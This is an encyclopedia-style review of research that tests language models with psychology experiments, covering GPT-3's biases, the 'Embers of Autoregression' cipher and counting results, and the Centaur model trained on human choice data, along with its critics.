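# Cognitive scientists' comparisons of language models with human cognition

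## Treating GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments (2022–2023)

Cognitive scientists study how people reason, learn and decide, mostly by giving them carefully designed tasks and looking at what they choose. Since 2022, some have given the same tasks to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that can answer questions and follow instructions. Developers train LLMs on large amounts of text, mainly through next-word prediction, also called autoregression. Given the start of a text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's internal weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes the result as a statistical model of the relationships between words and phrases in the training text. To produce an answer, the model picks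 a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as examples of helpful replies.

Many psychological experiments are designed so that two ways of solving a task, such as habit and planning, lead to different choices. The pattern of choices then shows which method a participant used. This makes the experiments more useful for studying how a model reaches its answer to a reasoning problem than knowing its training task or its benchmark score, since a model can score well by picking up accidental regularities in the questions.

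"Human-like" has at least four meanings in this work. A model may give the same answers as people, err on the same problems and in the same direction, react to each win or loss in a long series of choices as a person would, or use the same underlying process. Evidence that a model is human-like in one of these ways does not show that it is human-like in the next. For example, a child and a pocket calculator both give 12 for 7 + 5, but they use different processes to get it.

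### Twelve vignettes

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) proposed treating an LLM as a participant in a psychology experiment. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They mostly used its largest version, Davinci, with the "temperature" set to 0 so that it gave the same answer whenever it got the same prompt.

"Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3" begins with twelve vignettes, short written scenarios with a question, from classic studies of judgement. One describes Linda, who is outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most people choose it anyway, and so did GPT-3. Another vignette asks how much a ball costs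 if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The correct answer is $0.05, but GPT-3 answered $0.10, the answer that first comes to mind for most people.

GPT-3 did better than people usually do on other problems. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that a blue cab caused an accident. People tend to neglect how rare blue cabs are when judging whether the cab was blue. The correct probability is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 0.41, and GPT-3 answered 0.4. In Peter Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants choose which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, but GPT-3 gave the correct answer, A and 7.

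Six of GPT-3's twelve answers were correct and the other six were mistakes that people commonly make, so Binz and Schulz counted all twelve as human-like. This standard was generous, since GPT-3's answers to the cab and card problems passed even though most people answer them differently. None of the twelve answers would have looked odd coming from a person, but this does not show that GPT-3 answered as a typical person would.

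Small changes to the vignettes produced answers that looked odd. When the cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 chose A and K. Asked how likely it was that the cab was black, in a city where every cab is green or blue, it answered 20%, which appears in the story only as the witness's error rate. Binz and Schulz (2022) list the exact prompts in the appendix to the preprint of the same paper. In one of them, "the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", and GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost $0.10.

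Binz and Schulz saw two problems in these results. The famous vignettes, or texts much like them, were probably in GPT-3's training data, so it might have memorized the correct answers. Its answers also depended heavily on wording. Binz and Schulz judged the new mistakes to be unlike human ones, but this is less certain because they report no human answers to the altered versions. A hurried reader could easily miss that the second "bat" should be "ball", though it is much harder to imagine one giving a black cab a 20% chance.

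### Gambles and slot machines

To avoid the training-data problem, Binz and Schulz switched to experiments that a program could generate as text, one trial at a time. After each trial, the program added the model's choice and its result to the prompt. GPT-3's training data might have included descriptions of such experiments, but the model could not have memorised the particular runs.

In the simplest task, GPT-3 chose between two described gambles, for more than 13,000 pairs from an existing dataset that included human choices. Binz and Schulz measured regret, the expected payoff of the better option minus that of the chosen one. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, did better than chance but somewhat worse than people, while the three smaller versions did no better than chance. When Binz and Schulz worded 2,500 of the gambles in twelve different ways (a question or a request, dollars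 or euros or coins, different option labels), Davinci did better than chance with ten of the twelve wordings.

They also looked for six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people in their 1979 work on prospect theory. GPT-3 showed three:

- a certainty effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes even at a slightly lower expected value
- an overweighting bias, by which the step from a 1% to a 2% chance counts for more than the step from 41% to 42%
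- a framing effect, by which preferences change when the same choice appears as a gain or as a loss.

GPT-3 did not show the reflection effect, which is the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses (the paper's definition reverses this). It also did not show the isolation effect, where a preference depends on how a choice is split into stages, or the human tendency to care more about the difference between $10 and $20 than about the difference between $110 and $120.

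GPT-3's choice probabilities in the preprint show a framing effect. In one version of the problem, the player receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the player receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the sure option leaves the player with $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-3 took the gamble with probability 0.52 in the first version and 0.62 in the second, a modest shift in the same direction as people's. These pairs closely follow well-known originals, so the worry about training data applies to them as it does to the vignettes. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports similarly mixed results for GPT-3 on other effects. The model showed four of them, including priming, in which one word makes a related word easier to process,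 but not anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate.

In the horizon task, the player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, F and J, whose payouts vary around an unknown average. The player has to discover the odds, which a described gamble would state. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, which show either each machine twice or one machine three times and the other once. The player then has either one free choice or six, and knows which. Trying the less familiar machine makes sense when the player has five more choices in which to use what they learn, but much less sense when the game is about to end. Choosing an option because less is known about it is called directed exploration. Random exploration means sometimes taking the option that looks worse.

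The analysis concerns the first free choice. For games with unequal information, Binz and Schulz fitted the equation

P(less familiar machine) = σ(w₁Δ + w₂h + w₃Δh + b)

where Δ is the average reward of the less familiar machine minus that of the other, h is 1 if six free choices remain and 0 if only one does, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Someone who explores in a directed way has a positive w₂: with rewards equal, a longer future makes the less familiar machine more attractive. People show this. GPT-3's w₂ was −0.15 ± 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero. A similar equation for the games with equal information showed that GPT-3 favoured the better-paying machine without always taking it, which Binz and Schulz read as a rudimentary form of random exploration. But people scatter their choices more when the game is long, and GPT-3 did not.

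Even so, GPT-3 played better than people on average, with a mean regret of 2.72 against 3.24. The timing of the losses helps explain this. In the long games, people lost more than GPT-3 on the first free choice but then improved faster, and by the last choice they were slightly ahead, though not significantly. One would expect this pattern if people were accepting early losses to gain information they could use later. The average score alone doesn't show this difference in method.

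The result held up fairly well under rewording. GPT-3 did better than people in eleven of twelve versions of the task, and it did not explore more in longer games in any of them. It leaned even further towards the more familiar option when the story was about investment funds instead of a casino and the option labels were the original ones. In the preprint, Binz and Schulz suggest that some of this habit comes from next-word prediction itself, because if "Option F" has just appeared several times in a text, it is a good guess for what comes next.

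### Planning and causes

The two-step task distinguishes habit from planning. A player chooses between two spaceships. One reaches planet X with probability 0.7 and planet Y with probability 0.3, and the other has the reverse odds. On arrival, the player trades with one of two aliens and gets either treasure or junk. Each alien's probability of giving treasure changes slowly over the rounds, while the ships' probabilities stay fixed.

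Suppose the player takes the ship that usually goes to planet X, but it lands on planet Y, where an alien gives the player treasure. A player who learns by habit, which researchers call model-free learning, tends to repeat whatever action came before the reward, and so boards the X ship again. In model-based learning, the player plans using a model of the environment. This player credits planet Y with the treasure and tends to switch to the Y ship, which gets there seven times in ten, compared with three in ten for the X ship. If the X ship had landed on X as usual and the player had found treasure there, both kinds of player would have repeated the choice, and the experimenter could not have used that round to tell them apart.

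Binz and Schulz ran the game 200 times with 20 rounds each. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of ship after the rare route led to treasure, and more likely to repeat it after the rare route led to junk. Planning would produce both shifts. In a second version, with a musician on a magic carpet in place of the space traveller, the first shift appeared again, but the second was too small to be statistically significant. GPT-3's choices showed signs of planning, but people in this task usually show a mixture of planning and habit. Binz and Schulz also noted that the result seemed at odds with GPT-3's intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

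The last task tested whether GPT-3 could distinguish observing a variable from setting it. A barometer reading helps predict the weather, for example, but not if someone has moved the needle by hand. In the text version, GPT-3 first got records of 20 wine casks, showing which of three substances, A, B and C, each contained. It was then told either that A produces both B and C (a common cause) or that B produces A, which produces C (a causal chain). Finally, it had to estimate how many of 20 new casks would contain C, given either that a tester had found B in them or that someone had added B by hand.

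Under the common-cause account, A causes both B and C, so finding B suggests that A is present and that C probably is too, whereas adding B by hand gives no evidence about A. Under the chain account, B causes A, which causes C, so the estimate for C should be the same whether B was found or added. People follow this pattern. GPT-3's estimates for added B were correct under the common-cause account, but it gave the same estimates under the chain account, making no use of the difference between the two structures. Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct answers were probably accidental.

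They attributed both main failures, in exploration and in causal reasoning, to how such models learn. People ask questions and act on the world, while an LLM passively receives text, and it is very hard to learn what interventions do from text alone. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, because every model in them had learned from text in the same way.

### Replies to the study

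Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) called the work an admirable first step in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary in the same journal. They regretted that Binz and Schulz could not use their results to explain why GPT-3 succeeded on some tasks and failed on others, and added that behavioural scientists have used such experiments on people for over a century and still have a long way to go. A person with time and motivation may work through Wason's cards by trying out different choices and imagining what each would reveal, holding the possibilities in working memory. Shiffrin and Mitchell thought GPT-3 unlikely to use such explicit strategies because it has no working memory. They noted that people's answers also depend on context, though perhaps not in the same ways. They also thought there might be a deeper similarity, since people store vast numbers of experiences, the model takes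 in vast amounts of text, and both may exploit the correlations in what they have taken in.

In a letter to the journal, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*, Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) took up the caveat about training data. A model that reproduces text written by people will also reproduce their biases, whether or not it has anything like the human process behind them. In *Interview with Massimo Stella*, from the University of Trento's Department of Psychology and Cognitive Science, where he works, Stella gave examples of what else to study: overconfidence, and "hallucination", where a model fills gaps in its knowledge with invented text. Experimenters who look only for the errors people make will tend to miss the errors peculiar to models.

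Binz and Schulz had themselves also asked whether an experimenter should treat GPT-3 as one participant or as many, but had no answer. GPT-3 is a single model, but it learned from the writing of a great many people.

### Human-like errors that disappeared

Binz and Schulz had tested one family of models on three items copied from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball problem. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski's *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a 2022 preprint revised and published in 2023, used 150 new puzzles modelled on that test and compared a wider range of models, from OpenAI's GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, with 455 people. One puzzle asks when a cave was half full if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills it in 60 days. The correct answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting. They scored each answer as correct, intuitive (the tempting error) or atypical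 (anything else).

They added 50 semantic illusions, which are questions containing a hidden false assumption. An example is "Which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid?", when the church is actually in Barcelona. These questions need no arithmetic, and a model's answer counted as intuitive only if the model gave the church's correct location when asked directly.

| | Puzzles: intuitive error | Puzzles: correct | Illusions: correct |
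|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 88% |

The earliest and smallest models mostly gave atypical answers, and one answered that the cave would be half full after about 10 days. Larger models made the tempting error more often, and the largest GPT-3 models made it more often than people do. ChatGPT almost never made it. OpenAI's models therefore resembled people on these problems only for a time, and by 2023 the newest ones differed from people because they answered correctly.

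Psychologists often explain the tempting error by distinguishing System 1, which is fast and automatic, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Hagendorff and colleagues argued that GPT-3's errors could only come from something like System 1, because a model that produces one word after another has no inner workspace in which to reconsider. Their argument depends on how the model is built. The errors alone could not show which kind of process produced them, since a person may also reach the tempting answer by deliberating badly.

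Unlike its predecessors, ChatGPT usually wrote out intermediate steps, which helped but could not account for most of its improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because much of the algebra was bad. When they made ChatGPT give the shortest possible answer with no reasoning, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95% to 88%. Greater size was also an unlikely cause, since OpenAI had made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model for conversation.

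Michal Kosinski, one of the three authors, took the results as a reason to stop denying that such models understand. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) quotes him asking why people credit a person with understanding for doing something but look for another explanation when a model does the same. The paper Kosinski co-wrote is more guarded, stating that AI typically operates in fundamentally different ways from people even when the outputs are alike.

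ChatGPT may instead have solved the puzzles because it had seen enough similar ones in training. In one experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues put solved puzzles of the same type before each new one, and GPT-3's accuracy rose without any written reasoning. Two examples raised it from 2% to 92% on machines-and-widgets puzzles, where the answer is a number already in the question. About 30 examples raised it from 0% to 78% on bat-and-ball puzzles. The researchers thought exposure in training was a likely explanation for ChatGPT's results on the puzzles, but a less likely one for the semantic illusions, which have no common formula to pick up. They couldn't check because OpenAI had published too little about ChatGPT's training.

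## Failures predicted from next-word prediction (2023–2024)

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 tests designed for people and then looked for an explanation of its mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues instead used the way developers train LLMs to predict in advance which problems would be hard for the models. The preprint covered two models, and the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), covered five.

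McCoy and colleagues use a teleological approach, their term for understanding a system by asking what problem it developed to solve. Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. A trait that evolved for one use can also cause trouble in another. The human spine evolved from that of four-legged animals, which is one reason walking upright can cause lower back pain. An LLM acquires most of its abilities by predicting the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected traces of that training, which they call "embers of autoregression", to remain when someone uses the model for arithmetic or code-breaking.

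### The argument from Bayes' rule

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People in online forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. To decode a message, one moves each letter back by the same number of places. Each message has only one right answer, and the method is the same whether the hidden sentence is ordinary or strange.

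An LLM's task is to find the most probable output for a given input. Bayes' rule splits this probability into two parts:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer fits the input. Here it is the probability that encoding the candidate sentence would produce the coded message. The second term, the output probability, is how likely the answer is as ordinary text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong sentence a likelihood of zero, so the second term would have no effect. But a neural network learns its estimates from examples, and they are unlikely to be perfect. If a wrong sentence has a likelihood above zero, it can score higher than the correct one by being much more probable as ordinary text.

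In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a rot-13 sentence that reads "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", and it answered "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by a single letter in rot-13 ("punatrq" and "punagrq"). Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's likelihood is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", and that "changed" is 50 times more probable in such a sentence. The weights are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for "changed", which gives "changed" a probability of 5/5.9, or about 85%. The model would usually get the word wrong even though the likelihoods favour the right one by nine to one. With more accurate likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.01, the probability of "changed" would fall to about 34%.

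McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem an LLM is trained to solve. They expect the LLM to behave as if it weighed these two terms, whether or not it actually computes them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a review that two of the same researchers co-wrote, places this argument at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level. An analysis at this level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, but not the steps the system takes, so a correct prediction of this kind is weak evidence about whether a model and a person use the same process.

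McCoy and colleagues predicted that models will be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even if probability should be irrelevant. They also predicted errors where a model's estimates of likelihood are least accurate. They expected an effect of task frequency, with models doing worse on rare tasks because the training text contains few examples of them. They expected improbable inputs to matter less, because neural networks usually cope with new inputs of a familiar kind and should fail only when the answer depends on having seen that particular input before.

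### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and reversing the words of a sentence. Most of these tasks can be solved by a simple procedure that works equally well for any input. They picked tasks that would provoke errors because, if a model got everything right, they could not tell what makes a problem harder for it.

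For the tasks that used sentences, they prepared three sets of them. The most probable sentences came from a news service, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second set, they used another language model to swap in unlikely words that kept the grammar intact, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In most tasks, each model had 100 examples per condition. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

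| Task | Condition favoured by the theory | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Likely answer: 51% | Unlikely answer: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely answer: 97% | Unlikely answer: 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Likely answer: 83% | Unlikely answer: 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Likely input: 21% | Unlikely input: 11% |

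Output probability had a statistically significant effect in nearly every combination of model and task. Exceptions included Gemini 1.0, which decoded no cipher messages correctly, and Claude 3, which formed rare acronyms about as well as common ones. The large gap on the swapping task is weaker evidence than it appears, because the task's inputs and answers share most of their words, so likely answers come with likely inputs. However, further experiments in the preprint suggested that the probability of the answers was the main cause.

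The "chanted" sentence came from a more specific test. The researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence into a similar but unlikely one, encoded the result in rot-13 and asked the models to decode it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the original sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. For example, GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own" in "a bridge of their owl", and "beige" as "big" in "a very beige responsibility". This supports the theory better than low accuracy alone would, because the theory predicts which wrong answer will appear. McCoy and colleagues noted that the same tendency helps when the odd word is a typing error.

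Counting showed a similar effect. The models counted lists of up to 100 words, and their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are more common in text than their neighbours. GPT-4's accuracy correlated at 0.84 with how common the number was and, in absolute value, at 0.70 with how large it was. Four of the five models, all but Llama 3, showed a stronger link with frequency than with size. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but only 17% when there were 29. Counting to 30 one letter at a time means passing 29, so GPT-4 was probably not counting that way.

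### Common and rare tasks

A shift cipher has 25 possible shifts. In a large collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found that the most common were 1 (the simplest example), 3 (which Julius Caesar used), and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with each of these three shifts, but less than 3% with any of the other 22. The size of the shift cannot explain this difference, because a shift of 2 is no harder to apply than a shift of 3. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy also had a peak at 13.

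When GPT-4 failed at a rare shift, it often produced a famous quotation. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities encoded with a shift of 10, it answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the Bayesian account. If a model has learned so little about a task that every candidate output seems to fit the input about equally well, its answer depends almost entirely on how probable each candidate is as text, and famous quotations are very probable.

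Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 could often multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. All five models were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, and better at forming acronyms from first letters than from second letters. These last two pairs are less convincing because people would probably also be slower at the rarer version. Pig Latin is a fairer test. It moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". The researchers invented a version called Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" instead. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were much worse at translating sentences into Boar Etruscan than into Pig Latin.

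As predicted, the probability of the input usually mattered little. The exception was a task in which the models gave the birthdays of public figures. All five did much better with names that are more common in text. A date of birth cannot be worked out from a name, so it has to be in the model's training data.

### Limits of the argument

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks and examples are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs cannot do the harder ones. In most of the experiments, they only stated the task and asked for the answer. When they had GPT-4 decode ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better with likely sentences and common shifts. A low score on one of these tests is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The scores also do not measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use, because the researchers chose the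 tasks to cause mistakes.

The results are good evidence that learning from text produces these effects, but it is less clear that next-word prediction itself is the cause. All five models were trained to predict the next word, so the experiments contain no comparison with a system trained another way. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that almost any system that learns from statistics would do better on common tasks.

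The researchers also left the later stages of training for future work, including training models to follow instructions. They reasoned that next-word prediction probably shapes a model more because it takes up far more of the training. This was a conjecture, and the length of a training stage may be a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour.

### A two-step comparison with people

The experiments did not test people, so they cannot show that the failures are unlike human ones. People also do better on tasks they have practised than on similar new ones, and find probable sentences easier to process. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that the strength of a language model's preference between answers helps predict which everyday reasoning problems people get right. McCoy and colleagues suspect that probability affects people less, because people can hold an abstract procedure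 in working memory and apply it to any case. This seems very plausible for ciphers, since someone who can move letters back by 13 places should manage 12 as well, but these experiments did not test it.

They recommend judging human-likeness in two steps. The experimenter first describes the model in its own terms, using tests based on how developers built and trained it, and then asks which parts of that description also fit people.

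Giving models tests designed for people skips the first step and can make models seem more like people than they are. A problem often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so an accurate model will give the same answers as accurate people however it works. Such tests can also fail to reveal mistakes that only models make. For example, someone designing a cipher test for people would have little reason to vary how probable the hidden sentence was, and so would not discover that this probability affects models' accuracy.

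*Embers of Autoregression* carries out only the first step. For the second, an experimenter could give people the same likely and unlikely sentences, with shifts of 12 and 13, and compare the size of each effect with the models' results. The conditions would have to be comparable for people and models, since people with pencil and paper, for example, would have an advantage over a model that must answer at once.

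### Reasoning models and later tests

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. One might expect this training to remove the traces of next-word prediction, since o1 could work through a cipher one letter at a time.

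On the original tasks, o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions, such as forming acronyms from the first or second letters of words. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Because o1's scores were often too close to 100% for an effect of task frequency to show, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted it more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded likely sentences about equally well from ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13, but did better with 13 when the sentences were less likely.

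OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps but reported their length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. This gave the researchers a measure of difficulty other than accuracy, a little like the response times psychologists record. In all four tasks where they varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers. It also used far more tokens for acronyms made from second letters than from first letters, although it got 99.9% and 100% right. But token counts hardly differed for three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks.

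McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The reasoning steps are themselves generated text and may drift towards probable wording, or o1 may follow a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-looking answer. They had no access to the steps, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied reinforcement learning in very small models whose training data they had written entirely themselves. The models learned from nine million text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails. If the lock has changed, only a hammer works. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, the probability that it has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. Before reinforcement learning, the models gave the hammer almost exactly these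 probabilities, 22% and 56%. Rewarding success changed the models' probabilities to 10% and 77%, closer to the best policy of trying the key twice and then switching. Later training can therefore override the frequencies that a model first learned.

When the original games showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, reinforcement learning did not teach the switch in any of the 90 runs and made it even rarer. With four to eight times as much of this training, the models learned it in 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level. Rarity in the first stage had slowed the later learning but not prevented it. These models are tiny and use only a simple artificial language, so the results show one way early training could have a lasting effect on a reasoning model, but not that this happened in o1.

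No full repeat of the eleven tasks on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist, but other researchers have tested parts of the argument. In December 2024, Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to decode English and nonsense words written in a shift cipher (*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, 2025). It got 100% of the English texts right with a shift of 3, 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. For nonsense words, the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%, so the common shift of 3 gave it no advantage.

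*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 shifts. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded about 80% of seven-letter words, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini decoded 98.4% at its highest effort setting. The test words were all probable, so the results do not measure the effect of output probability. They show that GPT-4's near-total failure on rare shifts in 2023 does not predict how newer models perform.

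Newer models may still fall back on familiar answers in other kinds of problem. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 well-known puzzles to make 149 new ones with different solutions. Models that solved the originals almost perfectly often gave the stock answer to the altered versions, and the reasoning model o3 got only 59.7% of these right. That figure is hard to interpret because some of the alterations are odd. In one riddle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the solver must decide whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald.

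*The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on Dutch word puzzles and found that accuracy on a puzzle correlated at about 0.45 with how common the answer word was. These puzzles involve guessing from clues, so favouring a common word can be sensible when several might fit. Favouring common words in a cipher can only cause mistakes, because the letters determine the answer.

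## Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices, and the tests of its critics (2025–2026)

Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 as OpenAI supplied it. They and many colleagues later trained a language model on records of what people had done in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) called this model Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* and presented it as a step towards a unified theory of learning, memory, planning and choice. Psychologists usually explain behaviour in each kind of task with a separate cognitive model, a small mathematical model whose parameters they fit to people's choices.

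The training data, called Psych-101, came from 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10.7 million choices. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text, with the instructions first and then every trial in order, including what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The tasks included playing slot machines, choosing between gambles, taking memory tests and sorting objects into categories.

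Centaur's developers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and left those weights unchanged. They gave each layer an adapter, a pair of small matrices that corrects the layer's output. If a layer turns an input X into XW, the adapted layer produces XW + αXL₁L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices and α sets the strength of the correction. L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers and L₂ expands them again, so the adapters contain only 0.15% as many weights as Llama. The training task was still next-word prediction, but only errors on the words that recorded a participant's response counted, so Centaur was not trained to predict the experimenters' instructions.

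### Predicting new participants

Binz and colleagues scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood over all choices. If the model gave probability p to the choice a participant made, its score for that choice is −ln p, so lower scores are better. A model that always gives two options equal probability scores 0.69. A model that gave only 1% probability to the participant's choice scores 4.6 for that choice, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising e to the power of minus the average score converts it back into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

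The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58 and the cognitive models 0.56, where lower is better. At these scores, the typical probability assigned to the choice a participant actually made was about 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Among the experiments that had a cognitive model for comparison, Centaur predicted choices better in all but one.

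Part of Centaur's lead over the cognitive models comes from how Binz and colleagues set up the comparison. They gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, so it could not allow for one person being more cautious than another. Centaur reads everything a participant has done so far and can adjust its predictions to that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers normally fit a cognitive model to each individual and test it on that individual's remaining trials. In two experiments, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each response without seeing the earlier ones, and it only matched the cognitive models.

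Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the effects of the task description and the history of people's choices separately. Without a task description, Centaur still beat cognitive models in some experiments. Without the choice history, it did worse in others. They concluded that much of its advantage came from patterns in the order of people's choices, and that it might have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task.

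In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text in three ways. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the key presses, or replaced the instructions with a false instruction to output the letter J whenever a participant's response was due, whatever else the text contained. (Some news reports described this as an instruction to choose "option A".) Centaur still beat the cognitive models in all four tasks they tried when the instructions were missing or false, and in two of the four when only the key presses remained.

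Liu and Ding inferred that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. But they had picked the four tasks on which Centaur did best, and in all four it predicted people's choices significantly better with the true instructions. The rest of the text also reveals much of the task. In one game, participants decide whether to plant trees, and each trial describes the tree, the key pressed, the points won and the points the other choice would have earned.

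Centaur's failure to follow the false instruction is weak evidence that it did not understand the instruction. Centaur is trained to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript showed a participant who kept pressing other keys. A person who understood the instruction would conclude that the participant was ignoring it and would predict more of the same. The researchers also scored Centaur against choices that people had made under the true instructions, so following the false one would have lowered its score. To test understanding, an experimenter would need to give people the false instruction too and see whether Centaur predicted their choices.

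In the broadest test of the shortcut idea, Oh and Gobet (2026, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on altered versions of 27 experiments. With the instructions removed, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When the researchers also replaced what participants saw and won with phrases like "a shape" or "some points", the figure fell to −12%, meaning the models did worse than guessing. It was −26% when little more than the choices remained.

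These models relied on the content of the experiments, and past choices alone were not enough on average, although Oh and Gobet found that they were enough in two of the tasks Xie and Zhu had used. Oh and Gobet's result may not fully apply to Centaur, which they did not test this way. The models had also never seen blanked-out text in training, so some of the collapse may reflect the unfamiliar format rather than the missing information.

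### Playing the whole experiment alone

All of these are predictive tests, in which a model sees a person's past choices and predicts the next one. In a generative test, also called open-loop simulation, the model plays the whole experiment itself and sees only its own earlier choices. A model can pass a predictive test and fail a generative one. Suppose a person plays one slot machine 50 times and then, when it stops paying, switches to another for 50 more. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly, but a model following that rule in a generative test would never switch machines.

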